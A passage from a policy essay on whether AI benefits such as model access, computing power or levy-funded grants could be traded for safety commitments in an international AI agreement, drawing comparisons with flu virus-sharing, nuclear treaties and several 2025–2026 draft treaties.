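The distinction matters because the two can secure different commitments. An ally might agree to stop dangerous AI systems from spreading in return for monitored access to a better model. China would be unlikely to halt its most advanced AI work for the same reward, because it would then have to trust the United States to share the technology that American work produced. Justen suggests that in a tense period China might even see attacking American data centres as safer. A share of control over the technology would reassure China more than any amount of aid, but an American government would be least willing to give that.

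The essay lists several ways to offer frontier AI without giving away much power. The United States could share models one to three generations behind its best, or narrow systems built for a purpose such as healthcare. It could also limit how fast a model runs or how many copies a country can use at once. Each restriction makes the offer safer but less attractive. The United States could also offer things other than AI technology, such as military protection or a place in discussions about how to test new models.

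If governments expect the United States to pay countries for slowing their AI programmes, some may speed theirs up so they can be paid to slow down. A club could reduce this incentive by basing payments on population or poverty instead of AI capability, but it would then have less to offer the few countries whose restraint matters most.

### Promises that could become cheap to break

A country that accepts limits on AI today in return for benefits later has to believe that the benefits will come. Justen discusses several ways the United States could make its promises more credible. It could start with small commitments and keep them, let an international body check its compliance, or write its promises into a treaty. The two sides could also take small, reversible steps. China, for instance, could halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke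 its word.

Another idea is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it deposits $50 billion with a neutral party and would gain $20 billion by cutting off its partners. Breaking the agreement would then leave it $30 billion worse off. But if advanced AI later raised that gain to $500 billion, the deposit would no longer deter it.

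The problem Justen finds hardest is that a country far ahead in AI might become so rich and well defended that sanctions, lost deposits and damaged alliances would hardly hurt it. Other governments might refuse a deal that would otherwise suit everyone if they merely thought this likely. The essay does not offer a solution.

OpenAI has already shown on a smaller scale how a promise can weaken as its cost rises. The company initially capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap to go to a non-profit organisation. The cap cost little while large profits were a distant prospect. Dennis and colleagues note reports that OpenAI later planned to abandon this arrangement to attract investors.

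Benefits delivered early are safer for the recipient, since the leading country cannot easily take back money it has paid or a power station it has built. Early delivery may not satisfy the most distrustful partners, because they fear the leader's future strength. They may insist on something that would still protect them after a betrayal, such as their own copy of the model, which would mean the leader sharing power as well as benefits.

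### What draft treaties offer

Researchers have also proposed treaty terms, which cover members' duties in much more detail than their rewards. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and recommended their own treaty. Members would regulate any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Public AI safety institutes would test these models, and governments would have to pause development of any that posed an unacceptable risk. Members would also require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power each customer used.

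The recommended terms include no payment or other material benefit for joining. Yet Scholefield and colleagues think that an effective agreement may need incentives, and they consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising. For trade, they cite a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules met common standards. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Certification would therefore bring access to markets, the same kind of leverage that James Love wants to use for pandemic vaccines. The incentive would be strong if the United States and China both took part, but much weaker if either stayed out.

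The most demanding draft is by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have every member do the following:

- ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed
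- get approval for runs above 10²² operations and let inspectors monitor them
- move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities within 120 days
- stop research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide

In return, members could keep using AI chips under supervision and buy more. A technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Scher and colleagues describe the right to make and own chips as a "positive incentive" to join. They also suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage membership, and imposing sanctions where stronger pressure is needed.

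This benefit is worth most to countries that can already afford chips. The trade rule permits chip sales but does not require anyone to supply or subsidise chips, so a poor country could join, accept inspections and still have no advanced chips. To get the equipment to make its own, a country would need the consent of every member of the executive council, initially the United States and China. Non-members could still rent computing power from members over the internet unless members blocked this too.

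The chip rule also resembles the coercion that worries Dennis and colleagues, because it restricts a trade and then offers access to it as a reward. The restriction does have a safety purpose, since the whole agreement depends on knowing where powerful chips are. But a government that does not share the drafters' fear of superintelligence would see the rule mainly as a loss.

| Proposal | What a member must do | What it gets | Is the benefit binding? |
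|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Test large models, pause the dangerous ones and oversee cloud companies | Protection from other members' unsafe AI | No material benefit in the recommended terms |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Enforce common standards and limit AI trade with uncertified countries | AI trade with certified countries | Members must restrict trade with outsiders |
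| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Ban the largest training runs, restrict research and put chips under supervision | Supervised use of chips and easier purchases | The trade rule is binding but guarantees no supply |

The preamble to the superintelligence agreement does state a wider aim to "preserve access to the benefits" of AI. It follows the preamble to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members. A preamble states a treaty's aims, so by itself it would give a country little claim if the benefits failed to arrive.

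### What governments have offered

The United States and China have both offered AI benefits to poorer countries. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China made "shared benefits" one of three basic principles and promised help with infrastructure and access to AI products. In 2024 the United States launched a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with a pledge of $100 million for training and wider access. The American export bank also lends poorer countries money to buy American AI technology, but it approved less than $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023. By comparison, a leading developer might spend $1 billion on computing for a single training run by 2027, according to an estimate cited by Dennis and colleagues.

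Dennis and colleagues do not describe a safety condition on any of these offers, though the export loans do require the borrower to buy American products. The larger programmes may win diplomatic support, and officials in the Trump administration have stressed the value of American AI exports in countering rivals' influence. That rivalry makes safety conditions harder to impose. If the United States demanded inspections before supplying a data centre, a government could ask China for one without them. The two countries would have to agree on the same conditions, or at least avoid undercutting each other.

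International talks have not produced such an agreement. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the international response to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding". Chesterman recalls that at a United Nations summit in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution to deal with AI. Governments did agree to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues thought it could be a good place to negotiate benefit-sharing, although they warned that the United Nations often moves too slowly for AI.

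They also saw promise in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, because it had included China and obtained safety commitments from major companies. But by the 2025 meeting the organisers had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in the name, and Chesterman reports that many attendees found it closer to a trade show. Many developing countries had little part in writing the existing rules. A United Nations advisory body looked at seven major AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries had joined none of them.

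Governments also do not own most of what they would be offering. Chesterman emphasises that a small number of companies decide which advanced models to build and when to release them. Justen acknowledges that some of the deals in the essay would be realistic only if the American government worked closely with these companies. Otherwise, it might have little to share beyond extra tax revenue. An agreement promising access to a company's model would therefore need that company's signature or a law compelling it to provide access.

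### Whether the benefits should have conditions

Some people object to using AI's benefits as a bargaining tool at all. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. Their five arguments draw on considerations that include human rights, the luck of where a person is born, and every invention's reliance on knowledge built up around the world. One of their examples is the Chamberlen family of London, which kept its invention, the obstetric forceps, secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, in contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free.

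If this is right, a sick child has the same claim to an AI tool that could help diagnose her whether or not her government admits inspectors. A safety bargain penalises people for decisions they did not make, and those who live under the least cooperative governments may have had the least say in them. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke raise a similar objection to trading viruses for vaccines.

The objection is strongest for essential goods. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recognise that the argument from human rights is weaker once people's basic needs are met, and that most of those needs can still be met without AI. They also think governments should restrict uses of AI that threaten human rights, such as surveillance by authoritarian states. Their position is therefore compatible with conditions on technology that could harm others.

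Governments could respect both concerns by providing medical tools, disaster warnings and internet connections without safety conditions, and reserving the conditions for large computing clusters and the most capable models. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and specialised applications, because these carry little risk. However, the conditional benefits might not secure much cooperation from the poorest countries, many of which need reliable electricity and internet access more than advanced chips.

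## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Indonesia was too poor to outbid other countries for early access to vaccines, but it had the viruses that vaccine makers wanted. It had both need and bargaining power because a dangerous flu strain can emerge in any country. With AI, countries rarely have both. The countries that most lack computing power and electricity have little that AI developers depend on, while those that could obstruct the industry are mostly rich.

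### What countries without frontier AI could refuse

Most governments have no frontier AI to limit, but an agreement could still need their help. How much they can ask in return depends on whether the United States, China or the AI companies could get the same help elsewhere.

| What a country could grant or refuse | How easily others could replace it |
|---|---|
| Sites and power for data centres | Easily before construction, much less easily afterwards |
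| Customs checks on AI chips in transit | Not at all on its own territory, though it may need chips itself |
| Critical minerals | Depends on how many other countries supply them |
| Reports of AI incidents | Often easily for models on a developer's servers, hardly at all for downloaded ones |
| Enforcement of AI limits at home | Not at all, but it matters only where someone could break the limits |
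| Votes and signatures | Easily for one country, not for a large bloc |

Energy could give some countries bargaining power. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes it as plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even for the United States. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, and the cool climates of Sweden, Canada and Finland reduce the energy that data centres need. But each country's position is weaker because there are several candidates, and a company that Finland turns away can try Canada. The leading countries also have most of the computing capacity at home. Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else.

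A host country's bargaining position improves once a data centre is running, because the owner cannot move it. The government could then threaten to cut off the electricity, but probably only once, because other developers would build elsewhere.

Minerals have an advantage over viruses in bargaining because a chip factory needs new material every month, while a company can copy a virus's genetic sequence. China has near-monopolies over some critical minerals and has used them to retaliate in its tariff war with the United States, according to a Reuters-based report in the Taipei Times (2026). A country with a tenth of the supply could do much less damage.

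Control of chip shipments comes closer to what Indonesia had. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At about $31,000 a chip, that would be around 5,000 chips. The superintelligence agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would require members to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of these chips. Only the local customs service can legally open a crate in its port, so inspections elsewhere cannot make up for a country that never inspects. However, the United States could respond by restricting chip sales to that country. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* mentions possible American fears of smuggling through Southeast Asia as a reason for such restrictions.

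Incident reports resemble virus samples because both can warn other countries early. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers may see the problem first. The American company Anthropic, for example, keeps data on customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, so an Indonesian report about misuse of that model might add little. If someone in Jakarta downloaded a model and ran it locally, its developer would not see the misuse, and Indonesia's report might be the only warning.

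Enforcement at home matters most in countries that could soon host a large AI project. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a deal that NATO members and China sign first. He tests its exit clause with the case of a country outside the deal that acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a country with money and electricity could become important very quickly. A country without either would give up almost nothing by promising to ban dangerous training, but it could not expect much in return.

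China and the United States are both recruiting countries to rival groups, which suggests that votes and legitimacy have some value. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Indonesia was among the founders (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The United States leads Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, joined both.

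*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls countries in this position "technological swing states" and attributes their leverage to their flexibility. The US government may try to take that flexibility away. A draft State Department letter to 35 partner countries says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with conflicting initiatives. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

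The two powers are competing for minerals, customers and political support, and a country can provide all of these without accepting any limits on AI. Their competition therefore does not yet create a market for safety cooperation. To demand benefits in return for accepting limits, poorer countries would probably have to act as a group that included the main mineral suppliers and the countries with the main transit ports, whereas Indonesia succeeded almost alone.

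### Middle powers with something scarce

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy AI. Several middle powers also make products essential to the industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Lawfare describes South Korea and Japan as holding similar positions in memory chips and manufacturing equipment.

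Vaccine makers could use older strains from elsewhere in place of Indonesia's viruses, but products such as ASML's chipmaking machines are harder to replace. A threat to withhold these products would still work slowly, because machines that ASML has already delivered would keep printing chips.

The holders also have much more to lose than Indonesia had. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots. Its planned computing cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. Some of those rules also cover chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their supplies to apply pressure, and hopes that mutual dependence will restrain everyone.

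That is sensible advice for keeping trade open, but a threat that nobody intends to carry out will not win many concessions. Control over market access is a quieter form of leverage and may be more useful. The European Union can refuse to let a company sell an unsafe model to European consumers, and Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave.

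The Netherlands and Japan do not need development aid. They would more likely ask for reliable access to the best models and a say in the rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for this, since its executive council starts with the United States and China but could admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development".

### The United States and China

An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would mainly need restraint from the United States and China, and no other country can supply that for them. Most countries also can't offer a benefit large enough to secure it. Ghana can offer a vaccine maker samples of a new virus, but it has nothing comparable to a lead in AI to offer the United States.

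The two powers would therefore mostly trade limits for limits. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for this than the flu contracts. Each side reduced its arsenal because the other did, and they checked compliance through inspections, satellites and exchanges of data. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also describes how the arrangement weakened. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year, and the United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but compliance became harder to verify.

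The governments of countries with vaccine factories are the flu system's closest equivalents to the frontier AI states, and they have no contracts with WHO. An AI agreement with promises from a hundred countries but none from the United States or China would have the same gap, but it would be much larger.

### Benefits that add to the danger

When countries share flu viruses, they send dangerous material to specialised laboratories and get back vaccine, which does not spread the disease. In an AI bargain, the benefit itself may be dangerous, because a country could use a computing cluster to train a forbidden model, and criminals could use a capable model to attack computer systems.

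This danger already exists with models that anyone can download. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, so wider access may also make some countries safer. But Dennis and colleagues warn that the harm from misuse and faster competition could outweigh the benefits of sharing.

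Pathogen benefits carry some risk too, since a new laboratory can have an accident with a live virus. But negotiators who ask companies for 20% of their vaccines do not have to worry that getting 30% would make the next pandemic more likely. Sharing more computing power could increase the danger from AI, so an AI agreement might have to cap the benefit that many governments want most.

AI has one advantage here because the benefit can come with a way to monitor the recipient. A country that accepts subsidised cloud computing also accepts the cloud company's checks on what it trains, whereas WHO cannot learn from a vaccine shipment whether the recipient is sharing its viruses. However, these checks leave the recipient with less privacy and less of the independence that some countries want from AI resources.

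### Access that a government can switch off

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Brookings explains that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality in real time.

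The US government was worried that attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found only minor, previously known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. The restrictions ended after about two weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release.

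AI providers could help enforce a safety agreement because they could stop serving a country almost as soon as it broke the rules, without cutting off everyone else. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were unavailable in several countries, including Iran and Russia, so companies can exclude users by location even if they cannot check nationality.

Governments that depend on these models have more reason to worry. The American order was not a response to anything Japan or Brazil had done, and neither could have prevented it by following safety rules more carefully. An agreement could require an independent finding of wrongdoing before a provider suspends access, and advance notice for hospitals and other essential users. Washington would probably insist on a national security exception, which would leave much the same gap as the force majeure clauses in the flu contracts.

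The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that inspecting one side of a bargain does not make the other side keep its promises. Iran accepted nuclear limits and monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran was complying, but it had no power to stop the United States from withdrawing in 2018 and reimposing sanctions. Iran later reduced its compliance.

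Sharing model weights shifts the risk to the provider, because a country that has downloaded them can expel the inspectors the next day and keep the model. But the country would miss later versions, and a model can fall behind in months. This gives the provider leverage similar to WHO's over flu companies. The provider could deliver each new version only after a successful inspection, while the recipient kept the versions it already had, so neither side would have to trust the other for long. This arrangement would suit low-risk models, such as those for diagnosing disease, because the provider could never take back a dangerous one.

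### Free models and rival offers

Publishing a virus's genetic sequence weakens the bargaining position of the country that supplied the virus and seeks benefits in return. Releasing an AI model for anyone to copy instead weakens the position of the country offering the benefits, because others no longer need its permission to use one.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A government that turned down a safety agreement would therefore get comparable models about four months later, provided it had the hardware to run them. This undermines Justen's suggestion that the United States could safely offer models one to three generations behind its best, because such a model might be worse than one the recipient could download for free.

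The gap in cyber abilities was larger, at six to seven months in October. A closed model's advantage in this area is worth more in a negotiation, but a government would also be reluctant to share these abilities.

Computing power keeps more of its bargaining value. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and 30 of those had the chips used for AI. People elsewhere can run smaller models on ordinary servers, but the largest models need equipment that many governments do not have. A country might therefore consider accepting inspections in exchange for a computing cluster, even if it would refuse them in exchange for a chatbot.

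It might also get a cluster from the other superpower. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Emily Weinstein, a former American trade official, said that China can often supply models and the infrastructure to run them free or at much lower cost. After the order to Anthropic, another former official, Saif Khan, predicted that much of the world would lean at least slightly towards Chinese downloadable models. Both worry about American influence, and they were making forecasts rather than measuring what countries had adopted.

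The Chinese alternative may become less generous. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment of some models abroad but not foreigners' use of models through a programming interface. A few days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). China was therefore still allowing open releases, but with more government oversight.

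American policy is also making it harder for Chinese companies to keep up. In November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays to new Chinese models. It attributed the delays to American limits on the use of overseas data centres and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to stop rivals from training models on their systems' answers.

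If both governments continue in this direction, free models may fall further behind, and access to the best models will become a more valuable reward. Poorer countries would have good reason to resent that, because the governments offering the reward would have raised its value by helping to remove the alternative.

### What a flu-style payment would raise

Unlike firms working on unknown diseases, AI companies and flu vaccine makers have customers every year, so a levy on AI companies' sales could start immediately.

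The flu payment is a rough guide to the rate. Manufacturers pay $33.7 million a year, about 0.37% of the estimated $9 billion market for seasonal flu vaccine. The true rate is probably a little lower, because makers of flu tests and medicines also contribute and the $9 billion excludes their sales.

If AI companies had revenue of $100 billion a year, a round figure assumed for illustration, the same rate would raise about $370 million. The real revenue base would depend on whether the agreement counted only companies that build models or also those that sell cloud computing and chips.

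| Use of $370 million | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month | A year's access for about 1.5 million people |
| Nvidia H100 chips at the 2025 price | About 12,000 chips, without buildings or electricity |
| Equal grants to the 118 countries outside the main AI governance initiatives | About $3.1 million each |
| A frontier training run costing $1 billion | Just over a third of one |

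The grants look like the best use of the money. With $3.1 million a year, a government could hire engineers, run an office for reporting AI incidents and train customs officers to recognise restricted chips. Even this small levy would give each country far more per year than the Partnership Contribution does. But it would not enable many countries to build advanced AI. The planned Noetra cluster would have more than twice as many chips as the table shows, and they would be of a newer type.

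Companies could easily afford the $370 million payment. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and the payment is about 0.05% of that. A levy on sales would still burden a developer that was losing money.

It is less clear why AI companies would pay. Unlike flu manufacturers, they do not need a regular service from any international body. A voluntary fund might do no better than the biodiversity convention's Cali Fund. To make payments reliable, governments would have to tax the companies or let only contributors sell in their markets.

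### Whether an AI agreement should wait for its benefit terms

The drafters of an AI agreement could copy the rule that delays the Pandemic Agreement until its annex is finished. Safety duties would then begin only after all the negotiators had agreed on who would receive computing power, access or money.

The best argument for waiting is that a country loses much of its leverage when it signs. Once it has let in inspectors and restricted its chip trade, the leading powers have less reason to negotiate over what they owe in return. Dennis and colleagues warn that the leading powers might break even the promises they have made. They also describe the lasting resentment over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the countries without nuclear weapons in a permanently unequal position. Negotiators may also never agree on a provision they leave for later. The Biological Weapons Convention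 has been in force since 1975 and still has no formal process for inspections.

The best argument against waiting is that AI could become much more dangerous during the talks. The Pandemic Agreement still had no annex 18 months after governments adopted it. If downloadable models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, the abilities that alarmed governments at the start of such talks would be freely available long before the talks ended. Poorer countries would suffer from that delay too, because they would share the danger from an AI disaster that crossed borders and, as Dennis and colleagues note, have fewer resources to respond. So they would gain something from limits on American and Chinese developers even if nobody paid them.

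Under the Pandemic Agreement, delay protects poorer countries from having to meet their obligations first. In an AI agreement, the heaviest duties would fall on the United States and China, where the most advanced developers are, so making the whole agreement wait would mainly spare those two countries. Either could prolong the delay by refusing to settle the benefits.

Separating the duties would therefore be better. The United States and China could limit their own developers as soon as they agreed on how to check each other. Scholefield and colleagues think that an agreement between the two could give other countries a powerful incentive to sign. Duties that mainly burden those other countries, such as inspecting cargo or accepting monitors in their data centres, would begin only once the money or computing power promised in return arrived. This follows the South Centre's proposal for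 pathogens, in which countries need not share samples until enough manufacturers have signed contracts.

This arrangement is weak because developers could move to countries whose duties had not yet begun. The leading powers could reduce that risk by limiting chip sales to such countries, but this would punish governments for waiting for their benefits. The leading powers could also start by paying the few countries most able to host large AI projects. That would make the agreement safer sooner, but most of the early money would go to countries that already have reliable electricity.

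Finke recommends that limits on AI last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. To keep the benefits from being postponed indefinitely, negotiators could set the same deadline for the benefit terms and let other countries' duties lapse if the leading powers missed it. Those powers would then have to deliver what they had promised or lose the inspections and customs checks that helped to enforce the limits.
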